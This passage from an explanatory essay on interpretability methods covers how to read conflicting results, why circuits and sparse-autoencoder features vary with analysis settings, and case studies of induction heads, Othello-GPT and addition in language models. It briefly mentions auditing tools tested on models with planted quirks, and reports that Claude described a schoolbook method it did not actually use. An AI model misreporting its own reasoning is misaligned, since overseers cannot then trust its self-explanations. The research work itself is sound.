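Both findings can be true because the two experiments measure different things. Tracing shows where restoring an activation brings back an answer, while editing shows where changing the weights can override it. A later layer could override the answer without having stored the original fact. The results were surprising because people had assumed that finding where a model stores a fact would tell them where to change it.

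Later work suggests that locating a fact before editing it can help if researchers find the right components and test the edits rigorously. In 2024 Phillip Guo and colleagues compared several ways of choosing which components to edit. Edits to the components that look up facts were more robust than edits to components chosen mainly for their effect on the output. They held up better when the researchers asked for the fact in a different format, and the models were harder to retrain to recover the old fact. Passing these tests is much stronger evidence of having found the stored fact than changing the answer to one question.

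### How to read a conflict

When two tools give conflicting results, they may be measuring different things, one of them may have failed, or the claim may be false. Each possibility suggests a different follow-up experiment.

Checking whether the tools measure different things takes the least work, so it makes sense to do it first. The researcher writes down what each result would establish by itself. A successful probe and an ablation with no effect, for example, can both be right, because a model can contain information that it doesn't use. To confirm this, the researcher can record the probe's score and the model's output after every intervention, as Palit and colleagues did. If changing some features affects only the score and changing others affects only the output, the tools were measuring different things.

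To find out whether a tool failed, the researcher needs to run it on a case with a known answer that is as similar as possible to the disputed one. A negative result needs a positive control, where the effect is known to be present, and a positive result needs a null control, such as a random direction of the same size. The likely faults differ between tools. If an ablation had no effect, the researcher can ablate several related components together in case they compensate for one another. If steering had no effect, they can try other strengths, and if a dictionary feature failed, they can use a direction fitted to labelled examples.

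A negative result is weak evidence if the tool misses most true claims, as activation oracles did on some of the models with planted quirks. Finding out whether a tool has this problem requires a positive control.

If both tools work on known cases and address the same claim, but only one supports it, the claim is probably false and something else produced the positive result. The researcher then has to say what that might be and run the kind of experiment Schupbach recommends to rule it out.

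Quirke's clock-time example applies several tests to the claim that one of Qwen's attention heads holds the instruction to add or subtract. The head passed the tests of necessity, decodability and reversal, but failed the transfer test.

These tests partly measure different things. Necessity and reversal show that the model needs the head for clock-time questions, which could be true whatever information the head carries. To find out whether the transfer moved any information about the operation, a researcher could fit a probe for it at a later layer and read the probe after the transfer. If the probe indicated addition but the model still subtracted, the transfer would have moved the instruction and something else would have overridden it.

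The transfer test itself might also have been at fault, so Quirke ran two positive controls. In the first, a direction that earlier research had linked to a task raised Qwen's success on a comparison task from 27 to 80 per cent when the prompt didn't make the task clear. But the direction never changed the answer when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite task, and the clock-time questions also state their operation. The second control used a tiny network trained to add and subtract. In one of three training runs, the network developed a compact internal state for the operation. Steering with that state changed the operation 94 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for the best random direction.

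Neither control involves an attention head in a large model whose prompt states the operation. A closer control would replace all the activations on the words that name the operation, starting at the first layer. This is nearly the same as changing the words, so the model should switch from subtracting to adding. If it did, the researcher could patch fewer and fewer components until the effect disappeared, to see whether the head mattered. If it didn't, the set-up would be faulty, and the lack of an effect from patching the head would be weak evidence.

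The most plausible alternative to the claim is that the head carries general information, such as that the question is about clock times. If so, the head would also be necessary, restoring it would repair the damage, and a classifier could learn something about the question from it. Passing these three tests therefore does little to favour the claim over the alternative. The two explanations would lead to different results only on the transfer test, and that result favoured the alternative, because moving the head between questions with the same operation had at least as large an effect.

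The model's mistakes could provide another test. If the head holds the operation, ablating it should often make the model add when it should subtract. For example, it would answer 3:30 when asked for the time 20 minutes before 3:10. If the head carries general information about the question, we'd expect other mistakes, such as answers that aren't times at all. The drop in the right answer's probability can't distinguish these cases.

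On the present evidence, the head matters for clock-time questions, and the model needs it while processing the question. The claim that it holds the instruction to add or subtract is probably false, but the lack of a positive control leaves some doubt. Quirke is similarly cautious, describing the failed transfers as limited to the heads, prompts and interventions studied.

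## One tool repeated with different reasonable settings

Researchers who combine several tools usually run each one with a single choice of prompts, ablation method, success metric and threshold for calling an effect important, though other settings would also be reasonable. If a tool's result changes with these settings, its agreement with another tool may only show that someone chose settings that made the two agree.

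In the earlier example, one positive result from a tool with a 30 per cent false-positive rate raised the probability of a claim from 20 to 40 per cent. Suppose the researcher instead tries five settings with independent errors and reports any positive result. At least one setting will be positive for 83 per cent of false claims ($1 - 0.7^5$) and nearly all true ones, so a reported positive raises the probability only from 20 to 23 per cent. Real settings share some errors, so the false-positive rate rises less than this. But a researcher can easily make this mistake unintentionally by adjusting the settings until the result makes sense.

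### The indirect object identification circuit

Much of the evidence on settings comes from the task that Sutter and colleagues used, in which a model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the indirect object. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, does this. On 100,000 such sentences, the model gave the right name a higher probability than the other name 99.3 per cent of the time.

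Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. They replaced part of a head's contribution with its value from a sentence containing three unrelated names, and measured how much the preference for the right name fell. After finding the heads that affect the output directly, they looked for the heads that affect those heads. They found a circuit of 26 heads in seven groups. Some heads detect that "John" has appeared twice, and others use this to steer attention away from "John". The "name movers" then copy the remaining name to the output.

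With the heads outside the circuit set to average activations, the circuit kept 87 per cent of the model's preference for the right name. A simpler circuit without the backup heads scored about as well, so this score didn't single out one circuit. When the researchers ablated all the name movers at once, the preference fell by only 5 per cent, because the backup heads took over.

Wang and colleagues also tested the explanation without using the circuit. If the model looks for the repeated name, repeating "Mary" should confuse it. The model preferred the wrong name 23 per cent of the time after an extra sentence about Mary, compared with 0.4 per cent after an extra sentence about John. The researchers concede that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

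*Case Study*, a web page assessing the circuit, points out that the researchers used the same family of methods to find and test it, and gave no margin of error for the 87 per cent. It also cites work by Miller and colleagues in which the figure fell below 50 per cent under other kinds of ablation.

### Thousands of ways to find one circuit

A multiverse analysis repeats an analysis under every combination of defensible choices and reports the whole spread of results. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, did this while keeping the model and task fixed, after publishing a plan with the decision rules.

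To find circuits, Mahale used fast attribution methods and kept the highest-scoring of GPT-2 small's 32,491 connections. The study varied seven choices, taking every option from published software:

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| How to score connections | 7 |
| How to ablate | 7 |
| Which altered prompts to use for comparison | 4 |
| How to measure the circuit's success | 4 |
| How strict a threshold to set | 3 |
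| How to word the prompts | 2 |
| Which random sample of prompts to use | 5 |

Only five of the ablation methods use altered prompts, so there are 22 combinations of ablation method and altered prompts, and 18,480 specifications in all. One scoring method crashed every time, which left 15,840 specifications. Of these, 7,561 each produced a circuit, and in the other 8,279 no circuit met the threshold.

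A short program then turned each circuit into the kind of statement a company might file with a regulator. Each statement gave the layers that mattered most (early, middle or late) and described the circuit as sparse, moderate or distributed, depending on its size. Two specifications picked at random led to different statements 73.2 per cent of the time. The most common statement (41.1 per cent) was that the behaviour depends on a distributed circuit mainly in early layers. The second most common (28.5 per cent) was that it depends on a sparse circuit mainly in late layers.

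The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document "the general logic of the AI system" and gives people affected by certain automated decisions a right to an explanation. Mahale proposes that a statement is fit to file with a regulator only if nearly all defensible specifications lead to it. Even the loosest version of this rule requires 80 per cent of specifications to agree, about twice the share that led to the most common statement. The passages Mahale quotes don't require a circuit, so a provider could document its system in another way. If it did file a circuit, the content would depend heavily on who did the analysis.

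Circuit size, which ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections, explains much of the disagreement. Mahale's counts imply that every circuit with at least 5,000 connections gave the early-layer statement, while most of those with 10 connections pointed to late layers. The small and large circuits might be partial descriptions of one mechanism, if the few strongest connections are near the output and larger circuits also include the many earlier connections that feed them. Mahale therefore also removed size from the statement and compared only circuits of the same size.

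| Comparison | Pairs with different statements |
|---|---|
| All circuits, statement covers layers and size | 73.2% |
| Same measure of success | 59.4% |
| All circuits, statement covers layers only | 57.3% |
| Same size, statement covers layers only | 27.1% |
| Random circuits of the same size, layers only | 38.2% |

The circuits did better than random selection, but an average of 27 per cent is still a lot of disagreement about where in the model the computation happens. There was no disagreement among the largest circuits, but for each size up to 2,000 connections, the full statements differed in 34 to 58 per cent of pairs.

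Mahale also reports that the median pair of circuits has an overlap of only 4 per cent (the number of connections in both circuits, divided by the number in either). This figure depends on circuit size too. In almost half of the pairs, one circuit has more than 25 times as many connections as the other, so the overlap would be below 4 per cent even if the larger circuit contained all of the smaller one. The low median is therefore weak evidence that the circuits describe different mechanisms.

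The study covers one small model and one task. Mahale planned to replicate it on another model, Pythia-160M, but had not done so when the paper appeared.

### Do different circuits compute different things?

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, found that circuits were unstable in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. They drew 100 random resamples of the prompts, searched for a circuit each time, and found that pairs of circuits overlapped by 56 per cent, averaged over models and tasks. They suggest 80 per cent as a tentative minimum for calling a circuit stable.

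Changing a circuit-finding tool's settings can change which connections it finds. On a task where the model has to complete a sentence with a later year, the tool found a circuit of 10 connections with one setting and 28 with another. The two circuits shared only three connections, although each matched the model's answers about 80 per cent of the time. Part of the instability comes from the model itself. In GPT-2 small, the exact effect of a connection on the output typically varied between prompts by about half its average, and the fast approximations that most circuit-finding tools use increased this variation.

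Circuits with different connections can still do the same thing. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models on a task that requires copying a word from earlier in a sequence. They varied how common the words were and found different circuits for common and rare words, but connections found only with rare words also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In the four larger models, a core that most of the word groups shared recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. The same tests detected a difference in small networks that the researchers had trained to use two separate mechanisms, so they could have found one in the Pythia models.

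Mahale argues that the circuits in *Explanation Multiplicity* are not interchangeable in this way, because they don't succeed on the same examples. Two of them agreed about as often as their accuracies would predict by chance (Cohen's kappa was 0.015, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). However, the smallest circuits were right only about 51 per cent of the time, and a third of all the circuits had just 10 connections. Two circuits that are close to guessing will succeed on different examples. A careful analyst would probably have rejected such weak circuits, so 73.2 per cent is likely to overstate how much careful analysts would disagree.

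The two studies are therefore compatible, because Makou and colleagues compared circuits that mostly did the task, using one extraction method and one threshold for each model, while Mahale included many circuits that didn't. Before treating two circuits as conflicting evidence about a mechanism, a researcher should check that both reproduce the behaviour and test each on the other's prompts.

### Dictionaries from different random starts

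Sparse autoencoders start training from random weights, which affect the features they learn. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders on the same data in the same order, changing only the random start. They counted a feature as shared if its closest match in the other dictionary pointed in a similar direction (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7). Only 30 per cent of features were shared for a dictionary of 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, and 42 per cent for a smaller one trained on Pythia-160M. Even with nine random starts, about 35 per cent of the features in a typical Pythia dictionary appeared in none of the others.

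Many of the unshared features had labels that predicted their activity well. A researcher who searches one dictionary for a falsehood feature and doesn't find it might therefore have found one in a dictionary trained from another random start.

Dictionary size also affects which features a sparse autoencoder learns. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) added features from larger dictionaries to smaller ones. Some improved the smaller dictionary's approximation of the activations, which means that it had been missing information. Others mostly repeated what it already had, sometimes by combining several of its features. For example, if a network represents three colours and three shapes, a small dictionary might learn six features, one for each colour and shape, while a larger one might learn nine, one for each combination,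 such as "blue square". The larger dictionary needs only one active feature per object, which training rewards, but it has no feature for "blue". Leask and colleagues also used a second autoencoder to break features down, and one for "Einstein" split into features such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". They recommend trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task.

The set of active features can also change when the meaning hardly does. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, started with sentences like "This is a shovel" and added up to five adjectives. Although a yellow shovel is still a shovel, typically 20 to 60 per cent of the features active on the noun switched off, and more did so as the adjectives accumulated. The overlap between sets of active features also did not match people's judgements of how typical things are of a category,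 such as a robin being a more typical bird than a penguin.

The model may still represent the shovel, because a silent feature may not mean that the concept is missing, as with feature absorption. In the middle layers, about 60 per cent of the lost features had been active earlier in the computation. The dictionary was the same throughout, so this problem is different from instability between training runs.

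Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 dictionaries on GPT-2 from different random starts to find what stays the same between runs. About 52 per cent of features reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the other runs, and about 10 per cent reappeared in at most 5 per cent. Deleting the unstable features had little effect on the approximated activations or on the model's next-word predictions, even when the researchers deleted four times as many of them as of the stable ones. Taken together, the unstable features covered much the same region of activation space in every run, but each dictionary divided that region differently, so a claim about the region might hold where a claim about a single feature would not.

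Stability also separates trained networks from random ones, which the automatic label scores in Heap and colleagues' study largely failed to do. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained dictionaries on a randomly initialised GPT-2, few features were stable. But a stable dictionary isn't necessarily better. An older type of autoencoder produced almost no unstable features, yet it approximated the activations less accurately.

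### Counting runs as witnesses

Researchers can often still support a claim if they limit it to what most runs have in common. Makou and colleagues recommend this for circuits, and Gerasimov and colleagues built more stable dictionaries by pooling the features that recurred most often. Making the claim vaguer helps less than one might hope. Even Mahale's simplest statement, which had only two possible versions, differed in 39.5 per cent of pairs.

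If a result appears under many settings, a quirk of one setting can't explain it, but a flaw that all the runs share still can. Gerasimov and colleagues trained all 96 dictionaries on the same text, so every dictionary could lack a concept that was rare in that text. A feature that appears in all of them should therefore count as one reliable piece of evidence, not 96 independent ones.

When the runs disagree, the tool may not support either side. In Mahale's grid, 48 per cent of circuits pointed to early layers and 44 per cent to late ones. A researcher whose probe favoured early layers could find 3,620 specifications that agreed with it, and one whose probe favoured late layers could find 3,299. Neither should count that agreement as support. Withholding judgement, as Trpin recommends for tied votes, would be more accurate. The 48 per cent also isn't the probability that the early-layer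 statement is right, because it depends on which settings the grid contains. For example, one measure of success accounts for 52 per cent of the surviving circuits only because the threshold almost never rejected circuits under it.

Fixing a tool's settings before seeing the other tools' results keeps researchers from picking settings because they produce agreement. To learn whether the answer would change under other settings, they also have to vary the ones that matter. In Mahale's grid, the measure of success mattered most, and the random sample of prompts made almost no difference. Getting the same answer on five random samples would therefore have shown very little about how much that answer depended on the other settings.

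## Three findings supported by many lines of evidence

Researchers have repeatedly tested a few claims about neural networks, using many different tools over several years. Three of them had unusually good support from the start: that language models learn from their prompts mainly through attention heads called induction heads, that a network trained only on lists of Othello moves keeps track of the board, and that language models add numbers by treating them as angles. Later tests confirmed parts of each claim and undermined other parts.

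### Induction heads and learning from the prompt

An induction head continues a repeated pattern. Suppose a story has mentioned "Mrs Dursley" and the model has just read "Mrs" again. The head attends to the token that followed the earlier "Mrs" and makes the model more likely to predict it. The induction head relies on another head in an earlier layer, which adds a record of the previous token to each token's activations. The induction head can then attend to a token whose predecessor matches the current one.

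Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, proposed that induction heads might be the mechanism behind most in-context learning in large models. In-context learning often means picking up a task from a few examples in the prompt, also called few-shot learning. Olsson and colleagues used a broader measure, which is how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. They chose it because it doesn't depend on which tasks a researcher picks, and they assumed that it correlates with few-shot learning on average.

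Olsson and colleagues offered six lines of evidence, drawn from 34 models. The first was timing. In models with more than one layer, induction heads formed between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training. In the same window, the gap in prediction error between the 50th and 500th tokens grew abruptly, from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats. One-layer models never formed induction heads and showed little in-context learning. When they altered the architecture so that a single layer could match on the previous token, one-layer models acquired in-context learning and deeper models acquired it earlier.

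They also ablated heads in small models. In models with only attention layers, almost all the in-context learning seemed to come from induction heads. In a model with 13 billion parameters, they found induction heads that did more than copy. One attended to the corresponding words when the model translated between English, French and German. Another, given lines such as "purple frog: 2", where the number stands for a type of phrase (here a colour and an animal), put about 65 per cent of its attention on earlier lines of the same type.

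The last two lines of evidence were arguments from what the researchers already knew. They had worked out how an induction head operates from the weights of a small model, and the same procedure should help any model predict later tokens. Large and small models also looked alike on all the measurements, so the mechanism was plausibly the same in both.

Olsson and colleagues rated how strongly each line of evidence supports two claims, that induction heads contribute some in-context learning and that they contribute most of it. The table gives the rating for "some" first and "most" second, with a dash where they gave no rating. MLPs (multilayer perceptrons) are the parts of a layer that process each token separately.

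| Line of evidence | Kind of test | Small, attention only | Small, with MLPs | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and learning appear together | Readout compared with behaviour | Medium / medium | Medium / medium | Medium / medium |
| Changing the architecture shifts both | Intervention on the design | Medium / medium | Medium / medium | Weak / weak |
| Ablating the heads | Intervention | Strong / strong | Strong / medium | – |
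| Some heads do abstract matching | Readout | – | – | Plausibility / plausibility |
| Mechanism worked out in small models | Analysis of weights | Strong / weak | Strong / – | Medium / – |
| Small and large models look alike | Analogy | – | – | Analogy / analogy |

The six lines of evidence support the most important claim, that induction heads cause most in-context learning in large models, much less strongly than six independent tests would. Ablation, the strongest line, had no results for large models, and the argument from similarity depends on the other five. Olsson and colleagues also described a rival explanation of the timing. The sudden change might occur when a model learns to combine its layers, which could let induction heads and other mechanisms appear together. The timing, architecture and ablation experiments also all measured in-context learning by the difference in loss between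 two token positions, so all three would be misleading if that difference was a poor measure of few-shot learning.

*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compares induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Function-vector heads, which Eric Todd and colleagues described in 2024, carry a compact encoding of the task that a prompt's examples demonstrate. Adding this encoding to a model's activations can make it do the task without useful examples. To score a head, Yin and Steinhardt shuffled the answers in a prompt's examples so that they no longer demonstrated the task. They then replaced the head's output with its average from unshuffled prompts and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.

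Few heads ranked in the top 2 per cent on both scores. But function-vector heads typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and vice versa, so simply ablating one kind would also remove some of the other's behaviour. Yin and Steinhardt therefore ablated each kind while sparing the top 2 per cent of the other. In models with over a billion parameters, ablating induction heads then reduced few-shot accuracy about as much as ablating random heads, whereas ablating function-vector heads still reduced it a lot. By contrast, the gap between token positions depended more on induction heads than on function-vector heads in models with more than 345 million parameters, although the difference shrank as the models grew.

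The comparison somewhat favours function-vector heads, because Yin and Steinhardt chose them for their effect on few-shot answers and chose induction heads only for their attention patterns. Testing on tasks they hadn't used to choose the heads reduces this bias but doesn't remove it. Their method also excludes heads that do both jobs. Even so, the original broad claim no longer holds. Induction heads continue repeated patterns and help make later tokens easier to predict, but in larger models few-shot learning depends mostly on other heads.

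### Induction heads since 2025

The timing argument has held up less well than the ablations. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested it by intervening on training. They trained two billion-parameter models on the same text. For one, the training objective ignored every token that an induction head could have predicted by copying, 31.7 per cent of the text. This model became much worse at continuing repeated random sequences, with accuracy 66 per cent below the ordinary model's. Only one of its 128 heads ever scored above 80 per cent on the standard test for induction heads, compared with 12 in the ordinary model. The gap between token positions never showed the sudden jump.

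The model still learned from examples whose answers it couldn't copy, such as naming Egypt's capital after seeing Greece's and China's. On 34 such tasks it averaged 19.5 per cent, against 20.6 per cent for the ordinary model. Some of the ordinary model's successes came from repeating an answer that happened to appear in the prompt. When Şahin and colleagues excluded examples that shared the target answer, their model scored 22.1 per cent and the ordinary one 15.1. Ignoring the same number of tokens at random had almost no effect on copying, so the loss of training data doesn't explain the difference in copying.

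The sudden change that Olsson and colleagues saw was therefore probably models learning to copy, with other forms of in-context learning developing separately. Function-vector heads still developed in Şahin and colleagues' model, which had few strong induction heads. This bears on Yin and Steinhardt's suggestion that induction heads might be a step towards function-vector heads. They had seen many function-vector heads start out as induction heads during training, and never the reverse. However, Şahin and colleagues' model kept some weak induction behaviour, the main results come from one training run per condition, and accuracies were too low to reveal much about harder tasks.

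Induction heads also seem to come in more than one kind. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes heads that copy single tokens from heads that copy whole words or names. The paper found a double dissociation in Llama-2-7B: ablating the token heads stopped the model from copying nonsense but didn't affect translation, while ablating the word heads damaged translation, synonyms and antonyms but didn't affect verbatim copying. With 32 token heads ablated, the model paraphrased sentences that it would otherwise have copied exactly. Llama-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B behaved similarly, but the result for Pythia-6.9B was less clear. The abstract matching that Olsson and colleagues noticed may therefore come partly from a separate group of heads.

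The causal account has held up well in simple settings. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) reduced a small network to 19 quantities and tracked them as it learned a synthetic task. Three grew large, and together they carried out exactly the steps of an induction head. The head formed slightly faster when the researchers removed the other 16.

Results from real models are messier. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) ablated the single best induction head in each of eight small models and tested how well the models could still complete copied sequences. This did significantly more damage than ablating random heads in three models, but the effect was weak or undetectable in the GPT-2 family, where other heads may have compensated. Ablating the MLP in the same layer did comparable or greater damage. The study concludes that induction circuits contribute to in-context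 learning, but does not claim that attention matters more than the MLPs.

How much few-shot learning depends on induction heads also varies with how a model is trained. Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, compared a conventional model with one whose layers they duplicated during training and one that applies the same block of layers repeatedly. Ablating the top induction heads reduced few-shot performance more in the other two models than in the conventional model. Function-vector heads remained important as well. *Case Study* gives its "Triangulated" grade to a narrower claim, that induction heads copy on repeated sequences, and this is the claim that has survived.

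### The board inside Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players place black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap at least one opposing disc between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, to continue lists of moves. They gave it no information about the board or the rules.

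After Othello-GPT was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time. Memorising games can't explain this, because another version that never saw a game beginning with one of the four possible opening moves still made illegal predictions only 0.02 per cent of the time.

Li and colleagues then used probes to test whether the network represented the board. Linear probes, which classified each square as black, white or empty, were wrong at least 20 per cent of the time, not much better than on a network with random weights. Non-linear probes, which are small neural networks, got the error down to 1.7 per cent at the best layer. The same kind of probe had an error of about 26 per cent on the random network, which suggests that the probe was not simply computing the board from a record of the moves.

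To test whether the network uses this representation, they adjusted its activations until the probe's output showed a board with one disc changed. Then they checked whether the predicted moves were legal on the altered board. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg later measured 2.72 prediction errors per board without the edit and 0.12 with it (*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, 2023).

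Nanda and colleagues also explained why the linear probes had failed. Those probes predicted each disc's colour, with 75 per cent accuracy. A linear probe that instead predicted whether each disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent reached 99.6 per cent.

A little algebra shows why the wording of the question matters so much. Let $m$ be +1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let $t$ be +1 when Black is about to move and −1 when White is. The disc is black exactly when $mt = 1$. Suppose the network stores $m$ and $t$ along separate directions. A linear probe can then compute only

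$$w_1 m + w_2 t + c$$

The disc is black at $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$, and white at $(1, -1)$ and $(-1, 1)$. The scores in each pair add up to $2c$, so the black scores can't both be higher than the white ones. A non-linear probe succeeds because it can multiply $m$ by $t$. The two kinds of probe seemed to conflict because they were trained to predict a label that the network doesn't store directly.

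The new probe also made a simpler intervention possible. Adding the "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations changed a disc's owner as effectively as the earlier method, with 0.10 errors per board. Adding the "empty" direction erased a disc with 0.02 errors per board.

Probing and editing aren't fully independent here, because both groups used their probes to decide how to edit the activations. In principle, the subspace patching illusion could produce success on both tests. But the rules of Othello determine which moves should be legal after a disc is changed, and an edit that merely disrupted the network would be very unlikely to produce the right list. Nanda and colleagues also found that some attention heads attend only to the current player's earlier moves and others only to the opponent's. This finding supports the "mine or yours" account without relying on the probes.

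The same paper contains evidence that the network doesn't rely only on its internal board to predict moves. From about the middle of the game, the network often had the correct moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. A simpler shortcut might be enough late in the game, when few squares are empty and most of them may be legal. Editing the board still changed the predicted moves in these positions, with only 0.112 errors, so the network seems to use both the board and some other method.

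### Othello-GPT after the first probes

Later work has mostly confirmed that the board is present. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) trained smaller versions of the network and found that one with four layers and one attention head per layer gave results similar to the full-size version. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the test with seven types of language model, including Mistral and Qwen2.5. They report up to 99 per cent accuracy at matching activations to the board without supervision, and similar board features across the models. These replications make it unlikely that the result is a quirk of one architecture, but they add less to the evidence that networks use the board.

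In 2024 Adam Karvonen and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on networks that had learned chess and Othello. Many of the resulting features corresponded to facts about the board, but the autoencoders recovered the board less completely than linear probes did. Without the probes and the known rules, a researcher might have concluded that the networks represented only fragments of the board, rather than that the autoencoders had missed part of what the networks represented.

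*OthelloGPT Learned a Bag of Heuristics*, a 2024 analysis that Karvonen co-wrote, argues that the network works out the board by combining many local rules instead of following one general procedure. For example, if someone has just played A4 and the discs beside it are in a certain arrangement, a neuron might push B4 towards "belongs to the player who moved". Such a rule could be wrong in some positions and still help when the network combines it with many others. This is compatible with a linear representation of the board, since the rules can write their results along the "mine" and "yours" directions.

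A 2025 study by Keyon Vafa and colleagues more strongly challenges the idea that the network has learned a general model of the game. When they trained Othello networks further to output the whole board, the boards the networks produced could contain errors and still allow exactly the right next moves. The networks seemed to favour information that distinguished legal moves from illegal ones. An accurate probe doesn't contradict this, since it shows only that information about the board is present in the network. Mechanistic Validity's *Case Studies*, a collection of assessments of published claims, similarly notes that the label "world model" suggests more than a board that a linear probe can read.

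### Three accounts of addition

Researchers also know the right answer to every sum, and they have described how language models add in three ways. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) concludes that three mid-sized models, one of them GPT-J, represent a number as a point on a helix. The description combines the number itself with its position on several circles:

$$a \;\rightarrow\; \left(a,\ \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T}\right), \qquad T = 2, 5, 10, 100$$

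Numbers that share a last digit have the same position on the circle with $T = 10$. The models can then add by rotating, which the paper calls the "Clock" algorithm. This requires multiplying the two numbers' coordinates, because $\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$. To add 36 and 59 on the ten-step circle, we turn 216 degrees for the 6 and 324 for the 9. The total of 540 degrees is equivalent to 180, the position for 5. On the hundred-step circle, 129.6 and 212.4 degrees add up to 342, the position for 95.

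The evidence comes from both readouts and interventions. At some layers, a nine-parameter helix for the sum fitted the last token's activations better than a standard statistical summary with 27 dimensions. Activation patching identified which components mattered most. In GPT-J, MLPs 14 to 18 appear to build the helix for the sum, and MLPs 19 to 27, with a few attention heads, turn it into an answer.

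This is good evidence for the helix but weaker evidence for the Clock. The paper treats a helix for the sum as compelling evidence that all three models use the Clock, although any method of adding could store its answer as a helix. In 2023 Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found a similar case in small networks trained on modular addition, where numbers wrap around as they do on a clock face. Some networks arranged the numbers in a circle but combined them with a different algorithm, which the researchers called the "Pizza".

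In 2024, Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues found that a small share of the MLP neurons in Llama 3 and several other models carried out most of the computation for addition. Each of these neurons tended to be active under a simple condition, such as an answer within some range or with a particular remainder. No neuron computes the sum alone, but when many neurons' conditions all fit 95, it becomes the most likely answer. Nikankin and colleagues tested this by ablating neurons whose conditions matched a given sum, which harmed performance much more than ablating others.

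In 2025 Anthropic's researchers applied circuit tracing, which follows how dictionary-like features influence one another, to Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. They found parallel paths, including one that roughly estimated the size of the answer and another that computed the last digit exactly, using features that respond when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. Together these paths gave 95. The researchers supported this account by suppressing groups of features and observing the effects. When they asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in school: adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. A behavioural test that relied on this explanation would have identified the wrong mechanism.

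### Do the accounts of addition conflict?

Much of what these studies found could describe one computation in different terms.

| What the model needs for 36 + 59 | Helix | Neurons | Paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rough size of the answer | The number itself and the slow circle ($T = 100$) | Active for answers in a range that includes 95 | Approximate path |
| Last digit | The fast circle ($T = 10$) | Active for answers that end in 5 | Exact path |

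Simple arithmetic connects the circles to the neurons. For a sum $s$, the wave $\cos(2\pi(s-5)/10)$ equals 1 when $s$ ends in 5 and is at most 0.81 otherwise. A neuron that subtracts 0.9 from this wave and outputs zero when the result is negative is active only for sums ending in 5. These neurons could therefore read or write the helix, and the paths could be groups of neurons that handle related conditions.

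The accounts differ on how the model combines the two numbers. The Clock multiplies coordinates, so the same components should help with many different sums. A lookup table stores the result for each pair of last digits, so the components for 6 and 9 should matter for 36 + 59 and 16 + 29 but not for 32 + 54. A researcher could test this by ablating the components that are most active on pairs ending in 6 and 9. A lookup table is more likely if the errors stay within those pairs. Errors on sums with many other endings would favour the Clock, provided that random ablations of the same size do less damage.

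Both accounts might also be right about different models. The helix study and Nikankin and colleagues both examined GPT-J, so researchers can compare those two accounts in that model. Claude 3.5 Haiku's weights aren't public, so outsiders can't look for a helix in it. The agreement between the table's columns shows that several models separate size from last digit, but it doesn't triangulate a single claim about one model.

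### What distinguished the parts that lasted

The claims that held up were those about a specific effect with a known right answer, not necessarily those with the most lines of evidence. For example, a repeated random sequence has one correct continuation, and the rules of Othello determine which moves are legal on an edited board. Researchers could therefore check precisely whether an intervention had worked, which made a false success unlikely.

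Some of the parts that failed used a stand-in measure to extend such a result to a broader ability. Olsson and colleagues showed convincingly that induction heads affect the gap in loss between token positions in small models. More ablations with the same measure would have repeated the error about few-shot learning, no matter how many models they covered. Yin and Steinhardt found the error by changing what they measured.

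Other weak parts of these findings were claims that a mechanism was the main or only one. Showing that a component matters doesn't show that nothing else matters more. Researchers had to compare induction heads with function-vector heads, and they would have to compare the Clock with lookup tables in the same model. In Othello-GPT, the internal board state affects the moves, but the network may compute both using local rules and shortcuts.

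The original papers already noted some of these weaknesses. Nanda and colleagues reported that the model sometimes computed the moves before the board. Olsson and colleagues had no ablation results for large models and rated none of their evidence about those models above "medium".

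## Developers' studies of their own production models

Companies that study the language models they sell can seldom check their results against a standard as clear as the rules of Othello. Nobody knows the right account of why such a model refuses a request, or whether it would behave the same way outside a test, so the companies combine tools that they can't fully validate. Anthropic has published several detailed studies of its own Claude models, though its practice may not be typical of the industry.

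### Tracing circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku

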